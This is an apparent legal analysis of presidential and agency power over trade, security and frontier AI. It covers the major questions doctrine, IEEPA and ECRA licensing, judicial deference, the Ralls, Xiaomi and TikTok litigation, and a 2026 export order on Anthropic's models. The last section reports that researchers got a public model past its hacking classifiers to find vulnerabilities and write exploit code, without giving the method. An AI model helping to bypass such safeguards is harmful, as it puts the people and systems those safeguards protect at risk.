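A student note in the Harvard Law Review, *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft* (June 2026), argues that Presidents have been exploiting this uncertainty. They once used national-security statutes mainly to pressure foreign governments in particular crises, as when President Carter used IEEPA to freeze Iranian assets during the hostage crisis. More recent Presidents have used the same laws to reshape American industry, and then asked courts to defer because the subject was national security.

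One of the note's examples is President Biden's decision in January 2025 to block the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion. He used section 721 of the DPA, which covers foreign takeovers that threaten national security. The security review had been inconclusive, and press reports said he had sided with his domestic political advisers over his National Security Advisor and his Secretaries of State and Defense. In 2018 Trump also imposed steel and aluminium tariffs on security grounds, although the Defense Department disagreed that imports threatened its ability to meet defence needs.

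Courts have traditionally deferred to the executive in foreign affairs because it has more expertise and can act quickly and secretly. The note argues that these reasons do not justify deference on long-term industrial policy, because officials had overridden their own security experts and rebuilding an industry takes years. It also points out that Congress gave Presidents broad trade powers for war, diplomacy and negotiation, but usually set narrow limits on powers to protect domestic industry. Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, two law professors the note cites, instead see a general habit of broad delegation in trade and economic security.

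The note's argument would be strong against a permanent licensing system for American AI developers, but weaker against a sudden order to keep one dangerous model away from foreign users, because speed and secrecy could matter a great deal in that case.

The note is less convincing when it treats precedent as nearly settling the matter. It relies partly on the eviction and student-loan cases, which show that the doctrine still applies in an emergency. But those cases involved domestic programmes with little connection to foreign affairs.

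### Is the doctrine weaker now?

In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, published in The Regulatory Review in July 2026, administrative law professor Ronald Levin pointed out that Kagan had reached the same result as Roberts for much the same reasons without using the doctrine. He saw nothing in Roberts's opinion to suggest that Roberts would have decided any question about IEEPA differently if the doctrine had not existed. Levin also thought that Barrett's support for the doctrine had become "nominal at best".

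Barrett and Gorsuch disagree about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch sees it as a rule that protects Congress, so officials who claim an extraordinary power lose unless Congress clearly granted it. He worried that Congress couldn't undo a mistaken reading of a doubtful statute in a President's favour, because the President could veto any bill to take the power back. Kavanaugh answered that Congress has other ways to push back, such as withholding money or refusing to confirm nominees.

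Barrett treats the doctrine as part of ordinary reading. In *Nebraska* she imagined a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. The trip is fun, but most people would say the parent had not authorized it. Barrett therefore expects Congress to be clear about big policy choices, but she would not reject the most natural reading of a statute to protect Congress. Gorsuch thought her example proved his point, because people expect clear permission before someone acting for another does anything so unusual.

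The disagreement matters when the best reading of a statute only slightly favours the government. Barrett could then vote for the government, while Gorsuch would probably vote against it.

Gorsuch also argued that Kagan had "all but" applied the doctrine, since she too had stressed how sweeping and unprecedented the President's claim was. Kagan replied that she was not a convert to it. Dreeben doubted that she would give up her generally favourable view of agency action in more routine cases.

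Levin is right that the tariff case is poor evidence that the major questions doctrine changes outcomes, but that doesn't mean the doctrine has lost its force over domestic regulation. Kavanaugh endorsed it in his dissent, and disagreed with Roberts about whether IEEPA satisfied it and whether it applied to foreign affairs. Six justices therefore still accept some version of the doctrine for domestic rules, though Barrett's is mild. The government has gained most where it can persuade a court that its rule concerns foreign affairs.

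### A licence for every frontier model

Suppose the President declares an emergency over the foreign theft and misuse of AI models, and the Commerce Department then forbids anyone to release a frontier model without a licence, even if the release is limited to American customers. The government cites both IEEPA and ECRA, the export-control statute.

The government would have a better textual argument for licences than it had for tariffs. IEEPA expressly lets the President act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise", and the Commerce Department already runs export controls largely through licences. A licence also looks like a milder form of the power to "prohibit". The Court rejected that argument for tariffs because a tariff is a tax, but a licence need not raise any revenue. In the binding part of his opinion, Roberts wrote that IEEPA's powers include control over "domestic actors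 engaged in foreign commerce", which would cover a developer that sells abroad.

IEEPA also applies to property in which a foreigner has "any interest", so the government could point to a developer's foreign investors or customers. Finally, it could argue that releasing a model in the United States effectively exports it, because people abroad may obtain it soon afterward.

The challengers would answer that IEEPA mentions licences only as a means of using powers over foreign-linked property, and that ECRA concerns exports. If a few foreign shareholders or customers were enough of a foreign link, the President could require almost any large American business to get a licence after declaring an emergency. No President has used either law to license an entire domestic industry.

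The table shows how each side might address the nine justices who decided the tariff case. The last column is a guess based on the justices' written opinions and covers only the part of the rule that applies to domestic releases.

| Justice | The government's best point | The challengers' best point | Likely view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts | He left open foreign-affairs powers other than tariffs | He distrusted an unlimited power that a President could unlock by declaring an emergency | Against the rule |
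| Gorsuch | Congress named licences, and the President has his own duty to defend the country | He cited an 1857 case in which a town could license liquor sellers but could not set a $1,000 fee that effectively banned them | Against the rule |
| Barrett | She looks for the most natural reading, and licences appear in the text | Read in context, both laws concern foreign dealings | Leaning against |
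| Kagan and Sotomayor | In the four earlier cases they read broad safety and emergency powers generously | They refused to let the word "regulate" carry a power that the rest of IEEPA did not support | Leaning against |
| Jackson | She also voted to uphold the student-loan plan | The committee reports describe IEEPA as a power over foreign property | Leaning against |
| Kavanaugh and Alito | Both laws concern foreign affairs, where they would not apply the doctrine | An American company selling to Americans is a domestic matter, and both have applied the doctrine to domestic rules | Open |
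| Thomas | He joined Kavanaugh's dissent | In his own dissent he would bar Congress from delegating core rules on life, liberty and property, and treated importing as a privilege outside that core | Open |

A challenger who wins over Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett needs two more votes. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson could supply them without accepting the major questions doctrine, by deciding that neither statute reaches purely domestic sales. The domestic half of the rule would therefore probably fail, even if the Court later adopted Kavanaugh's foreign affairs exception, because applying it would require treating ordinary American sales as foreign affairs.

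The export half would be much safer, especially under ECRA. After an older export law expired in 2001, Presidents ran export controls on IEEPA emergency declarations for 17 years, until Congress passed ECRA to give the controls a permanent basis. Del Terzo argued that Congress had thereby done part of what the doctrine requires. Challengers could still argue that ECRA does not clearly authorize controls on civilian AI at this scale, but they would be attacking a licence requirement in a law that Congress wrote for exports.

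The government would do better to issue the export controls and the rules on domestic releases separately, so that the export controls would be more likely to survive if a court struck down the domestic rules. It should also avoid charging developers for licences under IEEPA. Challengers could argue that a fee raises revenue, and six justices have already held that IEEPA does not authorize the government to do that.

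## How far do courts still defer to the executive?

Courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute, but they still give a lot of weight to the executive's factual judgments about national security. A government defending an order on frontier AI will therefore usually find it harder to show that the law allows the order than that the model is dangerous. Congress has exempted several of the powers the executive would likely use from parts of ordinary court review.

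### The meaning of a statute

For forty years, judges followed a two-step test from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The case concerned whether the Environmental Protection Agency could let states count a whole plant as one "stationary source" of pollution under the Clean Air Act. A judge first asked whether Congress had directly answered the question, and if so, followed that answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any "permissible" reading by the agency, even if another reading seemed better. The theory was that Congress had left the gap for the agency to fill.

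The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which fishing companies challenged a rule that made herring boats pay for the observers who monitored their catch. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law" and sets deferential standards only for an agency's policy choices and fact-finding. He also thought that many gaps in statutes are accidents, so it made no sense to treat every gap as a grant of power to an agency.

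Justice Kagan argued in dissent that many unclear statutes raise technical or policy questions, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein", and that agencies understand these better than judges do. Roberts answered that judges can learn from an agency's expertise without being bound by its conclusions. Kagan's concern applies to AI, because a judge may have to decide whether letting foreigners use a model over the internet is an "export" while knowing much less about the technology than the Commerce Department does.

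An agency's reading of a statute can still persuade a court. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), judges give it more weight if the agency thought the question through, reasoned well and has been consistent. A reading that dates from the statute's early years and has not changed since is especially useful. This helps the Commerce Department defend the industry surveys it has run for decades under section 705 of the DPA. It would not help a President who newly claimed that IEEPA, a 1977 law, allows the licensing of domestic AI.

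Congress can also give officials discretion outright. One of Roberts's examples was a law that requires reports to the nuclear regulator about defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a phrase the regulator is allowed to define. Words like "appropriate" and "reasonable" also leave room for judgment. In these cases the court decides the limits of the delegated power, then checks that the agency made a reasoned decision within them.

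The DPA's provision on defence contracts uses this kind of language, so a judge would probably let the President decide which contracts are "necessary or appropriate". But the judge would decide independently whether a power to "allocate" chips includes a power to license AI models.

A new AI law could combine the two approaches. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how Congress can write a basic definition into the statute and authorise an agency to issue and update a more technical one. The agency's definition would be easier to change than the statutory one but, like any agency rule, easier to challenge in court.

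The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* predicted that the end of *Chevron* would matter much more in the lower courts than in the Supreme Court, which had not deferred to an agency under the test since 2016. That is still a significant loss for the government, because nearly every challenge to an AI rule would begin in the lower courts.

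### Facts about national security

*Loper Bright* did not change how courts treat findings of fact, and courts have long been reluctant to disagree with the executive on national security. This is partly because officials may have secret information, and partly because a judgment about a threat is usually a prediction, which a judge has no good way to check.

The Supreme Court relied on the second reason in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine repair base, lost his job after the Navy refused him a security clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking problems. He appealed to a federal employment board. The Court held, five to three, that the board could not review the Navy's reasons for refusing the clearance, because outsiders are badly placed to predict who might betray secrets or to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Court said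 Congress could still allow such review by specifically providing for it.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court deferred to the government on the facts even though the case involved free speech. A statute made it a crime to give "material support" to designated foreign terrorist groups. The plaintiffs wanted to teach one such group, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, to settle disputes peacefully through international law. Congress and the State Department believed that even peaceful help could make a group look legitimate and free up its resources for violence. Six justices accepted this without requiring proof that the planned training would have those effects. But they said they were not deferring to the government's reading of the First Amendment.

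In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, restrictions on travellers from several countries, most with Muslim majorities. Immigration law lets the President suspend the entry of foreigners whenever he "finds" that their entry would be detrimental to American interests. The majority doubted that judges could examine how persuasive the President's finding was, and thought he had given enough reasons anyway, because his proclamation followed a worldwide review by several agencies. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that Trump's statements about Muslims showed that the security rationale was a pretext.

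None of these cases involved the government telling an American company what it could do with its own product, so they do not settle how much deference an AI order would receive. Their reasoning applies fairly well when officials claim that a foreign government plans to steal or misuse a model. It applies less well when officials claim that the model itself is dangerous, because the developer has probably tested it more than anyone in government. A judge would then be weighing the government's experts against the developer's, and it would not be obvious that the government's were better informed.

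Evans (2026), in *Trade, Tariffs, Sanctions and Security*, proposes that courts vary their deference with the kind of threat. They would defer heavily when the government is trying to stop an adversary from gaining an advantage, because the evidence is often classified and the President is acting close to his role as commander-in-chief. They would defer much less when the government is trying to strengthen American industry, because the evidence is mostly public and security is more likely to be a pretext for economic policy. Keeping model weights from the Chinese military would clearly belong in the first category. A safety rule for models sold only to Americans fits neither category well, although the evidence for it could still be secret.

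*Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft* notes that judges are also reluctant to question whether a declared emergency is real, but have sometimes checked whether the President's measure fits the emergency. The appeals court that upheld President Nixon's import surcharge in 1975 did this, and it warned that it was not approving different surcharges in the future. A President who declared an emergency over foreign hackers and then required a license for every domestic model could have trouble passing such a test, even if nobody doubted the hacking.

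### What Congress has shielded from review

Some executive powers are harder to challenge than ordinary agency rules because Congress has removed particular procedures or claims.

| Shield | What the challenger loses | What the challenger can still argue |
|---|---|---|
| ECRA's exemption from the APA | Public comment and all APA review | The government violated the Constitution, or officials plainly exceeded their power |
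| The DPA's own rulemaking procedure | The APA's rulemaking procedure, which the DPA replaces with its own | The agency broke the DPA's procedure, lacked authority, acted unreasonably or violated a right |
| The DPA's review bar for foreign takeovers (section 721) | Review of the President's finding and his decision to block a deal | The process was unfair or otherwise unconstitutional |
| The APA's foreign-affairs exception | Public comment | The exception does not apply, or the agency lacked authority, acted unreasonably or violated a right |
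| The President's exclusion from the APA | APA claims against the President himself | The order is unconstitutional or has no legal basis, usually in a suit against the officials who carry it out |

ECRA gives the government the most protection from legal challenge. Apart from constitutional claims, an exporter can argue only that the Commerce Department acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. That argument rarely works, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared it to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. In 2022 FedEx lost a challenge to a Commerce Department policy of holding carriers liable for helping to ship goods in breach of export controls, even if they did not know about the breach. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that FedEx had to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers, not just that it had misread the law.

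ECRA's exemption may even limit *Loper Bright*'s effect on export controls, because Roberts relied on the APA's instructions to courts, which do not apply to those controls. Challengers would reply that he described the APA as confirming a duty to interpret the law that judges have had since the early republic. Even if they are right, they would still have to show that the department's mistake was obvious.

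The Defense Production Act protects the executive less. An agency making rules under it normally has to publish them and allow at least 30 days for comments, though it can waive these requirements temporarily in urgent circumstances. A company can still ask a court to review the rules under the Administrative Procedure Act.

Agencies may also skip public comment on a rule that involves a "military or foreign affairs function". Some courts accept this only if public comment would have harmful international consequences. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio tried to settle in advance which rules qualify by declaring that all federal controls on moving goods, data and technology across the border are foreign-affairs functions. His declaration would not cover a rule about releasing AI models domestically, and courts can still review an agency's authority and reasoning.

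The President's exclusion from the APA matters most when Congress has left a choice to him personally. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to review a President's decision to close a naval shipyard in Philadelphia, because the statute did not limit his discretion. Courts can enforce the limits a statute does set, as they did in the tariff case.

### Ralls: a right to see the evidence

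The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) shows how a constitutional claim can go forward despite one of these shields. Ralls was an American company whose two Chinese owners were executives at a Chinese manufacturer. In 2012 it bought four small companies developing wind farms in Oregon, near a Navy site. It did not seek advance approval from the Committee, the group of federal agencies that reviews foreign takeovers for security risks.

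The committee decided that the purchase was a threat, stopped construction and restricted Ralls's access to the sites. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell. Neither he nor the committee showed Ralls the evidence against it.

Ralls sued, and a district judge dismissed the case. Section 721 of the DPA bars courts from reviewing the President's decision to block a deal, but the D.C. Circuit required clear and convincing evidence that Congress had also meant to bar constitutional claims about how he reached that decision. It found none in the text or the legislative history. It also held that judges could decide whether Ralls had received a fair process without second-guessing the President about the threat.

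Ralls owned the companies under state law, and the Constitution protects property from being taken without due process. The court rejected the government's argument that Ralls had given up its rights by buying the wind farms without prior approval. Before deciding, the President therefore had to tell Ralls what he was planning, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

No federal court had previously considered how due process applies to the committee, according to Wakeman's *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* (2014). But the victory was limited, because the court did not cancel the order to sell, and a President who followed the right steps could have made the same decision again. The law firm Akin Gump's *Court Orders CFIUS to Increase Transparency but Rejects Review of Presidential Determination* listed executive privilege, the President's claim to keep internal advice confidential,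 among the questions still open.

An AI developer could use *Ralls* to demand the unclassified evidence behind an order against its model. If the government had misunderstood a safety test, the developer could then point out the mistake. *Ralls* would help much less if the important evidence was classified.

### Xiaomi: a two-page memo

Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, won a broader victory in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. On 14 January 2021, in the last week of Trump's first term, the Defense Department listed Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company". An executive order based on IEEPA would then bar Americans from buying its shares from 15 March and require them to sell any they owned within a year. By mid-February the company had lost about $10 billion in market value.

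The department gave no reasons at the time. During the lawsuit it produced a two-page memo with two pieces of evidence. One was that Xiaomi planned to invest in 5G and AI, which have military uses. The other was that the company's chief executive, Lei Jun, had received a Chinese government award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".

Judge Rudolph Contreras accepted that national security cases call for "heightened deference", but he still blocked the restrictions on 12 March, three days before they were due to begin. He found three problems under the APA:

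- The memo did not explain how the evidence led to the conclusion. It also misquoted the statute, in a way that made the test easier to meet.
- The department had misread the law. To be listed, a company had to be owned by, controlled by or "affiliated with" the Chinese military or a government ministry, or else owned or controlled by an entity affiliated with the defence industry. The government argued that "affiliated" could mean sharing a common purpose. Contreras held that it required common ownership or effective control, a definition that the department used in its own regulations.
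- The evidence was too weak. Xiaomi's competitors also sold phones with 5G and AI, and more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award, including the maker of a well-known chili sauce.

The government argued that an injunction would put a company's interests ahead of the nation's security. Contreras was sceptical, because the government's lawyer could not identify any technology that Xiaomi had passed to the Chinese government, and the government had not used its listing power for almost twenty years. On 5 May he granted a similar injunction to another Chinese company in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2021). Six days later the Defense Department agreed to take Xiaomi off the list, according to *US Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List* (2021).

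The case is good evidence that judges will examine a national security decision when the APA applies, but the record was unusually poor. A longer memo with real intelligence about Xiaomi might have fixed the first and third problems, but it could have fixed the second only if the intelligence showed common ownership or control. Courts faced another dispute over a Pentagon label in 2026, when the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

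### Authority is the weak point

Executive action is more vulnerable in court to challenges to its legal authority than to challenges to its factual basis. In the tariff case, the challengers won without persuading the Supreme Court that the drug and trade emergencies were unfounded. An AI developer would likewise probably do better by arguing that a statute does not authorize the government's order than by arguing that its model is safe, unless the government's evidence is as weak as it was against Xiaomi.

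Export controls are the main exception. Under ECRA, a challenger has to show that officials plainly exceeded their power, so a doubtful reading of the law could survive even though it would fail under IEEPA or the DPA.

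## Why did the 2020 TikTok ban fail in court when the 2024 law survived?

The 2020 ban failed mainly because President Trump based it on IEEPA, which forbids the president to regulate the flow of information across borders, even indirectly. That limit did not bind Congress when it wrote a new law in 2024, so the argument that had beaten the government no longer applied. TikTok offers the closest comparison between executive power and statute, because the company and the alleged threat stayed much the same while the legal basis changed. The comparison is imperfect, because the government also had better evidence by 2024 and Congress drafted its ban more carefully.

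### The 2020 orders

TikTok is a short-video app whose parent company, ByteDance, is subject to Chinese laws that require it to help with intelligence work. On 6 August 2020, when the app had more than 100 million American users, Trump issued an order against it under IEEPA, relying on the emergency he had declared in Executive Order 13873. He said that ByteDance might hand Americans' data to the Chinese government and that the Chinese Communist Party might use the app for censorship and disinformation. A second order that day targeted WeChat, a messaging and payment app owned by the Chinese company Tencent.

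The Commerce Department then listed the business dealings that the TikTok order would prohibit. App stores had to stop offering TikTok and its updates from 27 September, and other companies had to stop hosting it or carrying its traffic from 12 November. The department did not forbid anyone to post or watch videos, and the government's main defence was that it regulated only dealings between businesses.

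On 14 August Trump also ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. This order came from a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment, the same process that had led to the order against Ralls.

### The Berman Amendment

IEEPA has always barred the President from regulating personal communications that transfer nothing of value. In 1988, after officials had seized shipments of magazines and books from embargoed countries, Congress added the Berman Amendment, which also bars the President from regulating the import or export of "information or informational materials". In 1994 Congress extended it to any "format or medium of transmission".

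Both limits apply to rules that work "directly or indirectly". Before 1988, courts generally accepted sanctions that obstructed the exchange of publications if the sanctions targeted trade in general.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (Nichols, 2020), a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., blocked the app-store ban on 27 September, hours before it was due to begin. He thought that TikTok videos were plainly informational materials, much like the films, photographs and news feeds that the amendment lists, and that cutting off the companies that supported the app therefore indirectly regulated those materials.

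The government objected that this reading would create an "IEEPA-free zone". It argued that Congress could not have meant to bar a President from preventing a foreign government's dominance of the country's data services. Nichols saw "something to this argument" but found no support for it in the text. The amendment also protects news wires, which a foreign adversary could equally use to spread misinformation. He accepted that China was a significant threat but found the evidence about TikTok itself "less substantial".

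Three TikTok creators, each with between 1.8 million and 2.7 million followers, won a broader order on 30 October. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania blocked all the prohibitions nationwide, because nobody could explain how to keep the app running for only the creators and their followers. She answered the government's complaint about an IEEPA-free zone by saying that Congress itself had created one. The government also argued that national security outweighed any harm to the creators, but she replied that Congress had already struck that balance and that the government had described the threat in hypothetical terms.

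Nichols blocked the remaining prohibitions on 7 December, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's second *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* ruling (2020). He reached the same result as Beetlestone but read "indirectly" differently. Beetlestone thought it enough that the ban would stop more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos, whereas Nichols looked at what the government was trying to control. He suggested that officials might lawfully shut down the New York Times for smuggling drugs with its newspapers, but could not cut off its paper and ink to keep out Russian propaganda.

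TikTok won under either test. In its own memo, the Commerce Department named propaganda as a target and included "text, images, video, and audio" in the data it wanted to keep from China.

The difference could decide a case about AI. Suppose a President used IEEPA to stop an American company from offering a model abroad because the model was good at hacking. Under Nichols's test, the government could argue that it was trying to control cyberattacks and that any loss of information was incidental. Under Beetlestone's test, it would have to show that the order's effect on the flow of information was minor.

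The company would first have to show that a model or its output counts as informational material. An earlier appeals court decision, which Beetlestone followed, protected mass-produced materials but let the government regulate those made to a particular buyer's specifications. A file of model weights that anyone can download looks more like mass-produced material, while an answer generated for one customer looks more like something made to order.

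### Two other grounds

In his December ruling, Nichols gave a second reason for blocking the TikTok ban, under the APA. The Commerce Department had said in its memo that TikTok was an unacceptable risk "barring a complete divestiture", meaning a full sale by ByteDance. Yet the government's lawyers admitted that the ban would have taken effect on 12 November even if ByteDance had sold the app by then. The department had neither considered making the ban depend on the sale nor explained why it hadn't, which Nichols regarded as arbitrary. Like the judge in the Xiaomi case, he expected reasons even on a matter of national security.

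The court in the WeChat case ruled on constitutional grounds. WeChat had about 19 million regular users in the United States, and many relied on it because China blocks most Western alternatives. One plaintiff, Elaine Peng, ran a mental-health charity for Chinese speakers and used the app to reach more than 400 clients, relatives and volunteers. Most of the clients were elderly, had limited English, or both.

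In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the WeChat ban on 19 September. She found "serious questions" about whether it violated the First Amendment and did not base her order on IEEPA. She called the government's security interest significant but its evidence "scant", according to WGBH's *Federal Judge Blocks Trump Administration's U.S. WeChat Ban* (2020). NDTV reported that she thought the ban restricted substantially more speech than necessary.

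All of these were preliminary injunctions, which keep a rule from taking effect while the case continues. The government appealed, but President Biden revoked both orders in June 2021 before any appeals court issued a final ruling on them.

### The 2024 act

Biden officials then spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating a security agreement with ByteDance. They eventually decided that its proposal would not reduce the risk enough, and the talks stalled. In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act.

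Like the 2020 prohibitions, the act applies to companies that distribute, maintain or update an app. It imposes heavy civil penalties for violations. It names TikTok and ByteDance directly, so no official had to make a finding before the ban applied to them. The President can add other apps that a foreign adversary controls, but only if they have more than a million monthly users and he determines through a public process that they are a significant threat.

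The act gave TikTok 270 days, until 19 January 2025, to avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture", a sale that the President found had ended the foreign adversary's control. The sale also had to rule out continued cooperation on the recommendation algorithm and any agreement to share data. The President could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was making progress.

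TikTok, ByteDance and groups of users challenged the act in the D.C. Circuit, where the act required such challenges to begin. They could no longer argue that officials had exceeded IEEPA or ignored an obvious alternative, so they relied on the Constitution. The court rejected all of their constitutional claims, as the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* explains. The Supreme Court took up only the First Amendment claim, heard argument on 10 January 2025 and ruled a week later.

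Free-speech cases often depend on how strictly the court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, which usually applies when a law targets what people say, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy because the law need only advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

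The D.C. Circuit had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the act. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment covered the act, then applied intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that TikTok could not escape the ban by changing what appeared on the app, because the act was about who controlled it. The Court also relied on the government's aim of keeping the data of 170 million Americans from China, an aim unrelated to any message in the videos.

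The government's concern about data hurt its case in 2020, because Nichols treated users' videos and images as part of the data, but in 2025 the same concern helped it show that the law was content-neutral.

The Court gave considerable weight to Congress's judgment. It called the security concerns "well-supported" and relied on Congress's determination that a sale was necessary (quoted in Bomboy, 2025, *Supreme Court allows TikTok ban to go into effect*).

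The Court unanimously upheld the 2024 law, and two justices wrote separate opinions, according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*. Justice Sotomayor would have held outright that the First Amendment applied. Justice Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral but agreed that it was constitutional. He also approved of the Court's decision not to consider classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers had not seen.

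The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow and depended on TikTok's scale and exposure to a foreign adversary. The ruling would therefore give much less support to a law aimed at an American AI developer.

### How much did the statute change?

| Difference | 2020 TikTok ban | 2024 act | Did the change require a statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on authority | IEEPA excludes informational materials and personal communications | IEEPA's limits do not apply | Yes |
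| Effect of a sale | The ban would begin anyway | A qualifying sale prevents or ends the ban | No: the Commerce Department could have included this |
| Evidence | A department memo, with limited evidence about TikTok itself | Nearly four more years of evidence, including the failed negotiations | Mostly no: executive officials ran the negotiations |
| Claims decided | IEEPA and the APA | The First Amendment | Yes: the act removed the other two claims |
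| Courts | Two district judges, in preliminary rulings | The D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court, in final rulings | Partly: Congress chose where the case would start |

If the executive had tried again in 2024 under IEEPA, with the newer evidence and an exemption if ByteDance sold the app, it would have resolved Nichols's objection under the APA. But the order would still have failed Beetlestone's test, because it would have stopped the same exchange of videos. It might have passed Nichols's test if officials had dropped propaganda as a reason and limited their concern to data such as users' locations. Better evidence alone would not have saved the order, because the Berman Amendment has no exception for serious threats.

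If Congress had enacted the 2020 ban word for word, TikTok would have had no arguments under IEEPA or the APA, but its First Amendment argument would have been stronger than it was in 2025. A ban that continued even after a sale would be hard to justify as a way of ending Chinese control.

The statute explains almost entirely why the arguments that won in 2020 were unavailable in 2025, but it explains much less about why the free-speech argument failed. No court had accepted that argument for TikTok in 2020. Nichols thought the company's constitutional claims raised serious questions but didn't decide them. Beetlestone refused an emergency order in September 2020, partly because she thought the creators' constitutional claims were unlikely to succeed. Beeler ruled for WeChat's users, but they had fewer alternatives than TikTok's users did.

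Congress's support probably also helped the 2024 law somewhat against the free speech challenge, since the justices mentioned that Congress had designated China an adversary. But courts also defer to the executive on foreign adversaries, so it is hard to say how much Congress's support added.

The TikTok cases may also make executive action look weaker than it is. IEEPA had an unusually explicit exclusion that fit a video app well, while most disputes over old statutes involve vaguer limits. No court struck down Trump's separate order requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok. ByteDance challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, which put the case on hold in February 2021 so that the Biden administration could review the matter. An existing power other than IEEPA might therefore have achieved much of what the 2024 act did.

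### What happened after the ruling

Biden said he would not enforce the deadline, which fell on his last full day in office (Fitzhenry, 2025, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*). TikTok went offline in the United States anyway but came back almost immediately (Wiggin and Dana, 2025, *Supreme Court Update*). Trump, who had tried to ban the app in 2020, now wanted to save it and had asked the Supreme Court to delay the ban.

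On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department not to enforce the act for 75 days. He postponed enforcement again in April, June and September. The act allowed a single extension of at most 90 days, so the later postponements had no clear basis in it. On 25 September he declared that a plan to move TikTok's American business into a new, mostly American-owned company was a qualified divestiture. The deal closed in January 2026, a year after the deadline.

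The act and its penalties remained in force throughout. Companies that hosted TikTok or offered it in their app stores were relying on the President's promise not to enforce the act. A President who opposed an AI law's limits on frontier models could likewise decline to enforce them, even after the Supreme Court had upheld them.

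## Was the June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's models lawful?

Part of the order was probably lawful, but no court ruled on the question. The Commerce Department had a good argument for controlling who could obtain the models' weights, but a much weaker one for controlling who could use the models over the internet, which was the part that affected customers. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, and a customer that had sued then dropped its case.

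### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both ran on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

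Amazon researchers found a way past those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the bypass as enabling a cyber weapon (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, and that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

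On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any other country, or to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reasons, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, also lost access.

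On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he left the controls on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised the government expanded early access to future models for testing.

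### A letter instead of a rule

In an "is informed" letter, the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025.

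When Commerce lists a technology by public rule, it describes the technology and gives it a classification number, so any company can check whether its product fits the description. The Biden administration wrote a rule in January 2025 that would have listed some model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

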